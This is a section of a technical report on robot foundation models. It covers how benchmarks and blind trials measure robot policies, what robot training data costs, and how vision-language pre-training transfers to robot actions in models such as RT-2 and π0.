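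Fei and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the data but kept the architecture fixed. They trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied recordings, which raised its overall score on the changed scenes from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra recordings contained the same kinds of variation as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would handle unanticipated changes.

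These failures occurred in 2025 models. *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a world-action model and about 86% for π0.5. The world-action model succeeded from new starting poses 96.2% of the time, but it still had trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene.

### What the June 2026 survey concludes

The survey *What Matters* concludes that varied data are the main source of a robot's skill in conditions like those in training, and that no change to the model can create a skill the data lack. When conditions shift, it finds that the model and its training objective matter most for keeping the skill. The type of test can therefore affect whether data or architecture appears to matter more, because a test that reuses the training scenes favors robots whose data cover those scenes well. The survey advises developers to add variety to the data until the gains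 flatten, and then to work on objectives and model structure.

The survey's conclusion about shifted conditions is weaker than it looks. The survey counts the training objective and post-training as part of the "model", so some of its strongest evidence for models concerns reinforcement learning, which changes how a policy learns but not its architecture. The retraining experiment by Fei and colleagues is also evidence against the conclusion, since data alone repaired most of the damage from new camera views. One could reply that new camera views no longer count as a shift once the training data include them, but then the conclusion is true almost by definition, because it covers only changes missing from the data. Developers need to know whether it costs less to record a kind of variation or to build a model that handles it, and the answer may differ between cameras and starting poses.

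The survey acknowledges that its evidence on changed scenes comes mostly from LIBERO and its variants. It found no published method or combination of methods that had closed the gap Zhou and colleagues measured.

### Blind trials at Toyota

Toyota Research Institute ran one of the most careful tests of robot data so far. Its 2025 paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, uses "large behavior model" for what this report calls a robot foundation model. The team kept the architecture fixed and varied the pre-training data, up to about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They then compared fine-tuned models with policies of the same design trained from scratch on a single task.

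The testers did not know which policy was controlling the robot. They tested the policies in bundles, running every policy in a bundle from the same starting scene, in random order, so that a change in the lighting would affect them all alike. To recreate a scene, the tester matched the camera view to an image of the intended layout. Each policy got 50 real trials or 200 simulated ones per task and condition, and other staff rechecked the scoring of about a quarter of the real trials. The team aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, because policies can't be told apart if they all always succeed or all always fail.

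Pre-training helped, mainly by saving data. Fine-tuned models matched the single-task policies with a third to a fifth of the task-specific demonstrations. In setting a breakfast table, a real-world task not included in pre-training, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. The advantage grew when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks that were part of pre-training, the fine-tuned model was significantly better than the single-task policies on 3 in normal conditions and on 10 with changes such as new lighting, textures and camera positions. Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained model was not consistently better than the single-task policies. Performance rose smoothly with more pre-training data.

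These results are clearer evidence for the importance of data than any comparison of commercial systems could be. But the study used only one architecture, so it can't show whether another design would have gained more from the same 1,700 hours.

By the formula above, 50 trials of each policy can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more, and 200 trials can detect differences of about 14. The Toyota team warns of "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". It also found that the way researchers rescale recorded movements before training often matters more than changes to architecture or algorithm. After its tests, the team discovered that a bug had wrongly rescaled some of its own pre-training data. In a smaller rerun in simulation, the corrected model performed about the same in normal conditions and better when conditions changed. The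 team did not measure how much results vary when the same model is trained again from a different random start. Other papers, including *Memory Without Curation* (2026), have begun to adopt the team's statistical methods.

### RoboArena

Toyota's approach needs a well-equipped laboratory, and that laboratory chooses the scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads the testing across seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction and runs two anonymous policies one after the other from the same starting position. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and picks the better one.

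Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies from these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets the chance that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))). A policy one unit ahead should win about 73% of the time. They added terms to the model for the difficulty of each task, because a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies doesn't show which is better.

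The first round had 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs. RoboArena's ranking agreed with the full results better than a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena because its own evaluators chose the tasks used in the full results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also criticises the benchmark for reporting no confidence intervals.

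Atreya and colleagues say that letting evaluators choose scenes freely makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. RoboArena is therefore better for identifying the strongest policy than for explaining why it is strongest. It can still offer a clue when policies differ in only a few ways. Some of the seven policies shared a base model but encoded actions differently, and those with richer encodings ranked above those that sorted each movement into simple bins.

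## The kinds of data a robot can learn from

Toyota's robots learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations on real robots, which is a lot for robotics but far less data than a language model trains on. Laboratories therefore also use data that wasn't collected on robots. A robot has to learn what a scene looks like, which movement to make, how hard to press and what its own body can do, and the most plentiful sources contain the least of this information.

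### Text and video from the internet

Text is the most plentiful kind of data. Potter cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and the biggest models train on tens of trillions. Xue, in *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model*, explains that text and captioned images can teach a model that a knife cuts tomatoes, but they leave out how a robot should move its motors to make the cut. The internet rarely contains that information because it is specific to the robot.

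Video at least shows movement. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, or roughly 300 million hours. That is probably far too low, because YouTube gains about 30,000 years of video every year at the upload rate Morris cites, 500 hours a minute. Many of these videos show people cooking or folding laundry. But software can only approximately track hands and objects in ordinary video, and Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from it in the foreseeable future.

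### First-person video with tracked hands

Egocentric video can fill in some of the missing movement. A headset films what the wearer sees and measures the position of the head and fingers. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes 829 hours recorded this way with Apple's Vision Pro headset, at the time the largest such collection of skilled hand movements. By November 2026 NVIDIA had a million hours, and it released 100,000 of them as Human-1M. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that the recordings still lack touch, joint torques (the turning forces in a robot's joints) and the limits of any particular wrist or gripper.

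Datasets of similar length can contain different things. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) consists of first-person video of manual work. Claru's catalogue entry, *Egocentric-100K*, gives its length as 100,405 hours and lists no hand tracking. Lightwheel's *EgoStandard*, part of a September 2026 release, is planned to contain 90,000 hours, all with hand poses but only 10,000 with full-body poses. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, likes this kind of video because it is cheap, varied and physically realistic.

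The filming is cheap. A Rest of World report republished by Scroll describes Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her fifties who films her chores six hours a day for 20 yuan ($3) an hour. Preparing the footage costs much more. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who estimated to ChinaTalk that each hour costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. Buyers may specify the lighting, the background or particular movements, and exclusive contracts can stop the seller from reselling the recordings. The total of 600 to 800 yuan is one person's estimate, and footage from headsets that track the hands during filming should need less preparation. But if the estimate is roughly right, most of the price advantage over teleoperation disappears.

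### Hand-held grippers and simulation

With a hand-held gripper, a person uses the same kind of two-fingered tool as the robot. The recording contains the view from the gripper, its path and how far it opens, which are much easier to turn into robot commands than the movements of five fingers. It doesn't include the robot's arm, so a person can twist a wrist or reach round an obstacle in ways that the arm can't follow. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours show how far this method can scale. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports that Chinese companies recruit collectors on social media for about 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day.

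In a simulator, a program calculates how a virtual robot and its surroundings move. The program can record every action and force exactly, including contact and touch signals that are hard to measure on a real robot, as Xue notes. But the calculated forces may be wrong. Goldberg says that simulated practice works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can measure precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. NVIDIA is nevertheless extending simulation to handling tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*).

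More computation produces more simulated data, but engineers still have to build the virtual kitchens and objects. NVIDIA gives this manual work as a reason for DreamGen, its system for generating robot recordings with a video model instead.

### What an hour of teleoperation costs

The largest open collection of teleoperation data is ABC-130K, which *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) introduced in June. It has 3,500 hours of recordings, in 130,000 episodes covering 195 tasks, and comes with another 400 hours of teleoperation in a simulator. An earlier collection, AgiBot World, has about eight times as many episodes but only 2,976 hours, because its episodes average less than 11 seconds. The number of episodes is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's size.

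An hour of usable data takes far more than an hour to record. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 analysis of Chinese data factories, estimates the cost of that hour mainly from figures on AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker. A reporter watched one station there record about 200 clips a day, or 36 minutes of data, so an hour of data takes about 1.7 robot-days. Each robot needs its own operator, paid 21 to 26 yuan an hour, which brings labour to 265 to 416 yuan per hour of data. The robot's share assumes a price of 308,100 yuan, the average for a humanoid from another Chinese maker, Leju. Spread over three years, that is 281 yuan a day, or about 473 yuan per hour of data. The total is roughly 740 to 890 yuan before rent, labelling and quality checks, while an hour of data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan.

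Across the whole building, AgiBot's robots each averaged less than seven minutes of data a day, because robots break down, staff are missing and scenes need rebuilding. At that rate, an hour of data would cost about 4,000 to 4,800 yuan. This higher figure is rough, since it combines press reports from different months, and a laboratory using cheap arms instead of humanoids would spend less on equipment. But even at the better rate, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year produces only about 110 to 140 usable hours. Adding 9,000 hours in a year would therefore take roughly 65 to 80 operators, compared with five if every hour of work yielded an hour of data.

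Teleoperation also has weaknesses that more money doesn't easily fix. In *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, Yan objects that almost every hour comes from similar robots in the same kind of laboratory or industrial setting. The data therefore fit the robot's body but may not fit the homes where it will work. Xue points out that the data also become less useful whenever the company redesigns the robot.

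### The robot's own attempts

When a policy controls the robot, the recording contains everything that teleoperation would record, plus the results of the policy's own mistakes. The main obstacle is getting a robot good enough to practise. Levine told Imbue, an AI company, that a robot learning to wash dishes by trial and error in someone's home would probably break the window, then the dishes and then itself. Laboratories are safer, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, an NVIDIA system in which physical robots run a loop of experiments on their own.

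Robots that already do a paid job can record data as they work. Goldberg, who co-founded the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, reports that its machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is about 190,000 hours, or 55 times the length of ABC-130K, but nearly all of it shows parcels. Data recorded this way can be very cheap. If a humanoid at Leju's price could work 20 hours a day without an operator, it would lose about 14 yuan of value an hour, though repairs and supervision would add to the cost.

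| Source | What it records | What it usually lacks | Amount in 2026 | Cost of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and captioned images | Words and still pictures | Movement, force, touch, the robot's body | About 300 trillion tokens of text | Very little to copy |
| Internet video | Moving pictures and sound | Exact movement, force, touch, the robot's body | At least 300 million hours on YouTube | Very little to copy |
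| Egocentric video with tracked hands | The wearer's view, head and finger positions | Force, touch, the robot's body | 1 million hours at NVIDIA, 100,000 of them open | About 100 yuan to capture, 500–700 to prepare |
| Hand-held gripper recordings | The gripper's view, path and opening | Force, touch, the robot's arm | 100,000 hours at Xiaomi | About 20 yuan in wages, plus equipment and processing |
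| Simulation | Everything the program calculates, including contact | Accurate friction and deformation | No fixed limit | Computing time and engineers' work |
| Teleoperation | The robot's cameras, joints and commands | Touch, varied settings | 3,500 hours in the largest open set | About 740–890 yuan at best |
| The robot's own attempts | The same, plus the results of its own choices | Touch, skills the robot doesn't have yet | About 190,000 hours at Ambi, mostly parcels | Wear, repairs and supervision |

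### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Goldberg used figures like these to estimate how far robots are behind language models. He started from a calculation by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

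The conversion is about right. Someone who read 250 words a minute nonstop for 100,000 years would get through roughly 17.5 trillion tokens, taking a token as three-quarters of a word. That fits the size of today's training sets. The conclusion is much less certain, because it assumes that a useful robot needs as much data as the newest language models. GPT-3 was already a capable general model, and it was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take about 1,700 years, or 15 million hours, to read at the same rate.

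Goldberg also assumes that the rate of collection stays constant. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would grow from one year of data to 100,000 years in about 17 years. His calculation leaves out surrogate data such as human video, of which NVIDIA holds a million hours, or about 114 years.

Cost may be a more useful measure than time. At 740 yuan an hour, 100,000 years of teleoperation would cost about 650 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion). Fifteen million hours would cost about 11 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) and take more than 100,000 operators a year. A large company could pay that, but Vedder's point about repetitive recordings would still apply.

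Goldberg accepts that Sutton will eventually be right and doubts only that the public and investors will wait that long. He proposes deploying robots sooner with engineered control and letting them collect data while they work, as Ambi does.

### Levine's case against substitutes

Real robot data are expensive, but Levine argues in *Sporks of AGI* (2025) against training mostly on cheaper sources. The essay is named after the utensil that serves as both a spoon and a fork but does neither job very well.

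Levine points out that engineers must decide how surrogate data, such as human video or simulation, corresponds to the real robot. For human video, they decide which finger positions count as a closed gripper. For simulation, they choose how slippery the virtual plates are and how much to vary them. Training then helps only with behaviour that the surrogate can show and the real robot can perform, and only where the model doesn't distinguish surrogate data from real data. More powerful models are better at telling them apart, so the surrogate data helps with less behaviour. Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by withholding the camera views that reveal them, but then the model has less information to act on. The engineers' choices therefore become the kind of built-in human knowledge that Sutton warned about, and they limit the model more as it grows. Levine concludes that surrogates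 should supplement a large base of real robot data, not replace it.

Levine's company collects such data, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right. Levine wrote in the comments that quite a few readers had called the essay obvious, with half finding it obviously right and half obviously wrong.

The best reply about the shrinking overlap is that a model's ability to tell two data sources apart does not by itself prevent it from learning from both. A reader of the essay made the comparison to language models, which can easily tell French from English, yet what they learn in one language helps them in the other. The reader suggested that robot training may lack variety, since many projects combine just one simulator with one real setup. If a model trained on data from hundreds of different bodies, it might be able to treat a human hand as one more body to learn from.

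Newer models also need less hand-made translation between human and robot movements. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, is a world-action model, so human video can train its predictions without anyone first translating finger movements into gripper commands. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that NVIDIA pre-trained it on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of gripper recordings and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. It also reports that the model's progress score on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video grew.

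GR00T 2 still needs some action data from a new robot before it can control it, which is consistent with Levine's conclusion. But real robot data made up only about 5% of the training mix. Another reader had complained that Levine's essay doesn't discuss how much real data a robot needs, and this now looks like the most important question for anyone with a data budget. If 5% is enough, most of the money can go into cheaper recordings, even if Levine is right that they can never fully replace real robot data.

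### Brooks on touch

Almost none of these sources record touch. Rodney Brooks argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots can't learn human-like dexterity without touch data. He mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoid robots on video of people at work.

Brooks, developing a point he made against Sutton in 2019, argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that people had already worked out how to record and transmit. Telephone engineers, for example, had found which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has done the same for touch, and there is no common way to record a sensation and play it back.

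To show how much video misses, Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and needs four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Teleoperation captures little more about touch than video does, because operators feel a crude signal at most. Brooks also thinks robots learn the wrong kind of thing, because people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch, whereas a policy only reacts to what it senses at the moment.

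The demonstration supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws. The woman did light the match, though she could still see it and feel the forces in her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. The video shows that touch makes people faster, but it doesn't prove that a robot could never do the task from vision. Surgeons have operated for years through robots that gave them little or no sense of touch. Goldberg discusses touch and vision in surgery, and cameras inside robot hands, in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*. Policies trained on ABC-130K can fold boxes and pull credit cards out of wallets.

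Many chores also need a less capable hand than lighting a match does. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that a robot can fold a towel with a precision of one to three centimetres, without finger sensing or strong wrists. Video may therefore be enough for laundry but far from enough for threading a cable that the robot's hand hides from its cameras.

Brooks is more convincing about the data themselves, although people have begun to record touch. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of first-person video synchronised with body movement, finger positions and touch, much of it from people doing professional work. NVIDIA has 10,000 times as many hours of video, but without touch data.

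## How language and image training reaches a robot's actions

Text and captioned images from the web contain no robot actions, but every vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model (VLM) already trained on them. Whether that training helps control the robot depends partly on how developers add actions to the model.

### From pixels and words to tokens

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a VLA treats camera images in a similar way. It cuts each image into small square patches, and a vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns each patch into an embedding of the same length as a token's. If the patches are 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 embeddings.

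Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, distinguish two kinds of image encoder. Those trained on captioned web images learn to link images with words, while those trained on images alone capture shapes and positions in finer detail. OpenVLA combines one of each.

The image and text embeddings then pass through the pre-trained model as one sequence. In each layer, a step called attention lets each embedding take in information from the others, so the word "spoon" in the instruction can influence how the model processes the image patches that show a spoon. The model then turns the result into a movement.

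### Movements as words

The simplest solution is to treat a movement as a few more words. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google, did this by dividing the range of each movement into 256 equal bins. Suppose the gripper can move at most 10 cm forward or back in one step. The range is 20 cm, so each bin is 0.78 mm wide, and a forward movement of 2 cm falls into bin 153. If the robot decodes 153 as the middle of that bin, it moves 1.99 cm.

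In one training example, the instruction is "I'm hungry", the plan is to pick up a chocolate bar, and the action is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first number sets whether to end the episode, and the other seven give the position, rotation and gripper opening, as in RT-1. On the made-up scale above, the three position numbers, 128, 124 and 136, mean almost no movement along one axis, 3 mm backwards along the next and 7 mm forwards along the third.

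One of Google's VLMs, PaLI-X, already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. For the other, PaLM-E, the team reassigned the 256 least-used tokens. The team could then train both models with ordinary next-token prediction. While the robot was running, the software allowed the model to output only valid action tokens.

Binning requires many more tokens on faster and more complicated robots. The two-armed mobile robots that π0.5 controls need at least 18 numbers per command and receive 50 commands a second, so one second of movement would take at least 900 tokens. Most would be redundant, because neighbouring commands are nearly identical.

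A method called FAST compresses sequences of robot actions. It uses a discrete cosine transform to describe the path of each joint or gripper as a sum of slow and fast waves, then rounds the size of each wave and gives common combinations of the rounded values a single token. For example, if a gripper is at 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm in four successive steps, the transform gives 3, −2.23, 0 and −0.16, which round to 3, −2, 0 and 0. Converting these back gives 0.19, 0.96, 2.04 and 2.81 cm, so two non-zero numbers now describe four positions with an error of up to 2 mm. Finer rounding would reduce the error but leave more to encode.

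Even so, the model has to produce the tokens one at a time. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement on a high-end desktop graphics card.

### Movements from noise

The original π0 avoids this delay with a separate action module that turns random numbers into a movement, a method known as flow matching. During training, a program mixes a recorded action a with random noise ω:

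x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

τ ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The module receives x, along with the model's representation of the images and the instruction, and learns to predict ω − a. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the prediction.

If the right movement is 2 cm and the random starting number is −1, the correct prediction is −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting a tenth of that ten times raises the number by 0.3 each time, from −1 to 2. A trained module has no recorded action to use, so its prediction is based on what operators did in similar situations. Different starting numbers can lead to different movements. This is useful if some operators reached round a cup on the left and others on the right, because the average of the two paths would hit the cup.

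The action module is much smaller than the VLM and produces the whole chunk of movement at once. π0 can therefore compute new actions about ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times a second for the version that generates FAST tokens.

### RT-2 and the first large gains from the web

The RT-2 experiments, now three years old, still show clearly what web training can add. Brohan and colleagues trained two VLMs on web data and the RT-1 robot demonstrations together, with robot data making up half to two-thirds of the mix. They compared the resulting policies with RT-1 and with other policies trained on the same demonstrations, in about 6,000 trials.

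| Policy | Pre-training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places | Concepts absent from the robot data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | No VLM | 92% | 32% | 17% |
| R3M | Video of human activities | 45% | 12% | Not tested |
| VC-1 | Visual training aimed at robotics | 63% | 10% | 11% |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | PaLM-E | 93% | 62% | 40% |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | PaLI-X | 91% | 62% | 60% |

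The web data roughly doubled the success rate with unfamiliar objects and places but made no difference on familiar tasks. The last column covers commands such as moving a drinks can to a picture of Taylor Swift or putting a banana near "the sum of two plus one". The smaller model, which has 12 billion parameters and is built on PaLM-E, did better on the arithmetic commands, 35% against 25%. The team attributes this to PaLM-E's pre-training data. The smaller model may also have had an unfair advantage with unfamiliar scenes, since PaLM-E had already trained on robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though without the actions.

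RT-2's larger version also has about 1,600 times as many parameters as RT-1, so the table alone can't separate the effect of size from that of data. A further experiment varied the training of a 5-billion-parameter version. Trained from scratch on the robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar conditions, far below RT-1. Starting from the web-trained weights raised this to 42%, and keeping web data in the mix during robot training raised it to 44%. The 55-billion-parameter version reached 52% and 62% with the same two methods. The large network therefore did poorly without web data, but more parameters helped once it had that data.

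R3M and VC-1 were also pre-trained on images or video, but they did worse than RT-1 in unfamiliar conditions. This suggests that visual pre-training alone is not enough and that training on images and language together matters. But RT-2 is also much larger and has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

The web data taught RT-2 no new movements. It could not pick up objects by the handle, wipe with a towel or fold one. In a test of pushing objects across a table, it moved to the correct object, a pen, but pushed it so that it rolled off the edge.

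### Removing one data source at a time

Physical Intelligence ran a similar test on a more varied mixture of data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. They had about 400 hours of recordings, made in about 100 homes, from the mobile robots that would do the job. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including stationary arms in homes, various laboratory robots, and web images with captions or questions. They then trained versions of the model without particular sources and tested them in mock rooms.

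| Source removed | Four household tasks | Picking up the object a person names |
|---|---|---|
| Web images and text | No significant difference | Significantly worse for unfamiliar kinds of object |
| Stationary arms in homes | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| Laboratory robots | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| Both sources of data from other robots | Worse still | Significantly worse |

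The web data mainly helped the robot find the right object, while data from other robots helped with the whole task. A model trained only on recordings from the test rooms did much worse than the full model, which was trained on the broader mixture and had never seen those rooms.

Each version of π0.5 had only ten trials per task, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from web data. Every version also started from a VLM already trained on web data, so removing that data from later training measures the benefit of continued training on it, not the benefit of the original pre-training. The two benefits differed in RT-2's 5-billion-parameter version, where starting from the VLM added 33 points and continued training on web data added only 2.

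Language also affects π0.5's actions through a written plan. Given "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a smaller step such as "pick up pillow", then chooses its movements from that step and the camera images. Removing web data from training made these plans significantly worse. So did removing examples in which people guided the robot step by step with spoken commands, although these made up only about 11% of the planning examples for mobile robots. Black and colleagues also let GPT-4 choose the steps from a list of common ones. This version did worst, which suggests that general knowledge of bedrooms was a poor guide to what this robot should do next.

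### How action training can damage the VLM

The action module starts with random weights, while the VLM is already pre-trained. Early in robot training, the module's predictions are bad, and the corrections that training computes, called gradients, flow back through the attention layers into the VLM. Driess and colleagues think these gradients overwrite some of what the VLM had learned. In one of their examples, a person told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and the robot picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

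Freezing the VLM and training only the new module protects what the VLM has already learned, but this approach scored 0% on folding shirts because web training alone had not given the VLM the information the module needed.

Their alternative, "knowledge insulation", trains the two parts on the same actions in different forms. The VLM learns to predict movements as FAST tokens, while continuing to practise on web images and text. The action module learns to produce the same movements by flow matching. It can use the VLM's internal representations, but a "stop-gradient" prevents its corrections from flowing back. The combined training error is:

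L = −Σ log p(next token) + α‖ω − a − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the action module's prediction and α sets how much its error counts. Because of the stop-gradient, the two terms adjust separate sets of weights, so α can be 1. When the robot runs, the module produces the movement without waiting for the tokens.

The clearest benefit was faster training. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new method to reach similar performance. Each step of the new method takes about 20% more computation, so it needed roughly a sixth of the computation overall. It also followed instructions better than π0 in several tests on real robots.

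The effect on overall success is less certain. On tabletop tasks from DROID, the new method scored 0.55, against 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for the version that outputs tokens, but each score has a margin of ±0.09, so the ranges overlap. In simulation, the new method set records on two parts of the LIBERO benchmark but reached only 85.8% on long tasks, where OpenVLA-OFT had scored 94.5%.

Knowledge insulation changes the training procedure but not the robot recordings, so it is evidence that more than data matters. But the team also found that a model without the stop-gradient could follow instructions well in some tests if it was still trained on web data, so extra data can partly substitute for knowledge insulation.

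### When the scene gives away the task

A VLA can also ignore the instruction because it didn't need it to predict the actions in its training data. In many robot datasets, each scene always appears with the same task. If every kitchen with an open cabinet comes with the instruction to close it, the model can predict the movement from the image alone. This may be why replacing the instruction with random letters made no difference to what the robot did in the LIBERO-PRO tests.

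In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this by training a VLA with the instruction hidden. They tested it in simulations including RoboCasa, a set of 24 tabletop tasks, and SimplerEnv, which recreates real robot scenes so that policies trained on real recordings can run in a simulator.

| Test | Instruction hidden | Instruction given |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
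| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| SimplerEnv | Near 0% | 55.2% |

LIBERO Goal is the only one of the four LIBERO sets where the same scene can be paired with several tasks. On the other three, a policy that had never received an instruction did almost as well as one that had, so a high score on them is almost no evidence that a robot understands language.

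More data of the same kind won't help. Once the model has the image, the most an instruction can reveal about the action is H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about instruction ℓ that remains after seeing scene v. This is 2 bits if a scene appears equally often with four instructions, and zero if it always appears with the same one, however many recordings there are.

Lian and colleagues instead changed the training objective, in a method called LangForce. It processes each example twice, once with the instruction hidden from the part of the model that prepares the action. An added term in the objective rewards action representations that make the instruction easier to guess than it would be from the image alone. LangForce raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. A small change to the architecture accounted for 2.3 points of the gain, and the new objective for the other 9.

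The method also helped a real arm pick up vegetables. The arm succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts with the method, and in 71 of 120 using the same model without it. With a block in a colour absent from training, success rose from 2 in 30 attempts to 9 in 30. π0.5 succeeded in 7 of 30, and the difference between 7 and 9 is too small to show which model is better.

Here, data and training method can substitute for each other. The researchers regard better data as the lasting solution and recommend recording scenes in which several tasks are possible. Their method gets more from the recordings laboratories already have, which would be expensive to replace.

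### Whether a better VLM makes a better robot

If web knowledge carries over to robots, a VLM that answers questions better should also make a better policy. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by turning nine VLMs into robot policies in the same way, with an action module that added less than 1% to each model's parameters. They trained and tested all nine on three simulated benchmarks.

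Pre-training itself made a large difference. On Calvin, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row in an unfamiliar setting, a policy built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL completed 3.86 tasks on average, compared with 1.38 when the same network was trained from scratch. On SimplerEnv, training from scratch lowered the success rate from 48% to 16%.

The choice of VLM had a less consistent effect. The correlation between a VLM's general ability and its robot score was 0.84 on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO's long tasks. Kosmos-2, the smallest model in the study, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter model beat the 30-billion-parameter one on all three benchmarks.

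These figures are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear. With nine models, a correlation must be above about 0.67 or below about -0.67 to be clearly different from zero, so the two negative correlations are compatible with no relationship or a modest positive one. Each model had only 96 trials on SimplerEnv, where chance alone could spread nine equally good policies over roughly 11 points, and the actual spread was 16. Zhang and colleagues also had to score the three VLMs outside the Qwen family on a smaller set of tests and then lower those scores by a factor they chose. Calvin, the benchmark on which better VLMs did make better robots, used 1,000 test sequences per model.

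Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL further on skills that seem useful to a robot, such as pointing at objects, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. None of the seven variants improved the Calvin score. One did 60% better on its own test of questions about robots, but its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 3.76. A developer who wants a better policy should therefore be wary of choosing a VLM by its answers to questions about robots.

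### Recognition, instructions and motor skill

Moving a robot arm seems to require different visual information than answering questions about images. When Zhang and colleagues froze the vision encoder of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model during robot training, its score fell from 3.86 to 2.86 tasks on Calvin and from 48% to 24% on SimplerEnv. Freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference, although they are only a small part of the language model.

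They then looked for the missing information with Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model. With its vision encoder frozen, the resulting policy scored 27.6% on SimplerEnv. They next trained the VLM to predict recorded robot movements from real photographs before building the policy. Training only the language part at this stage gave a final score of 28.0%. Training the encoder too raised it to 45.7%, even though the encoder was frozen again afterwards. Because the photographs were real, the gain came from the encoder learning from actions, which it needed to do, rather than from getting used to a simulator's graphics.

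These results and the earlier ones suggest fairly consistently that recognition transfers best from web text and images. A robot that has never handled a strawberry can still find one and put it in the right bowl if it already knows how to pick things up. The ability to follow instructions also transfers, but less reliably, because training the action module can damage it and repetitive recordings may never require it. Better training methods help most with following instructions.

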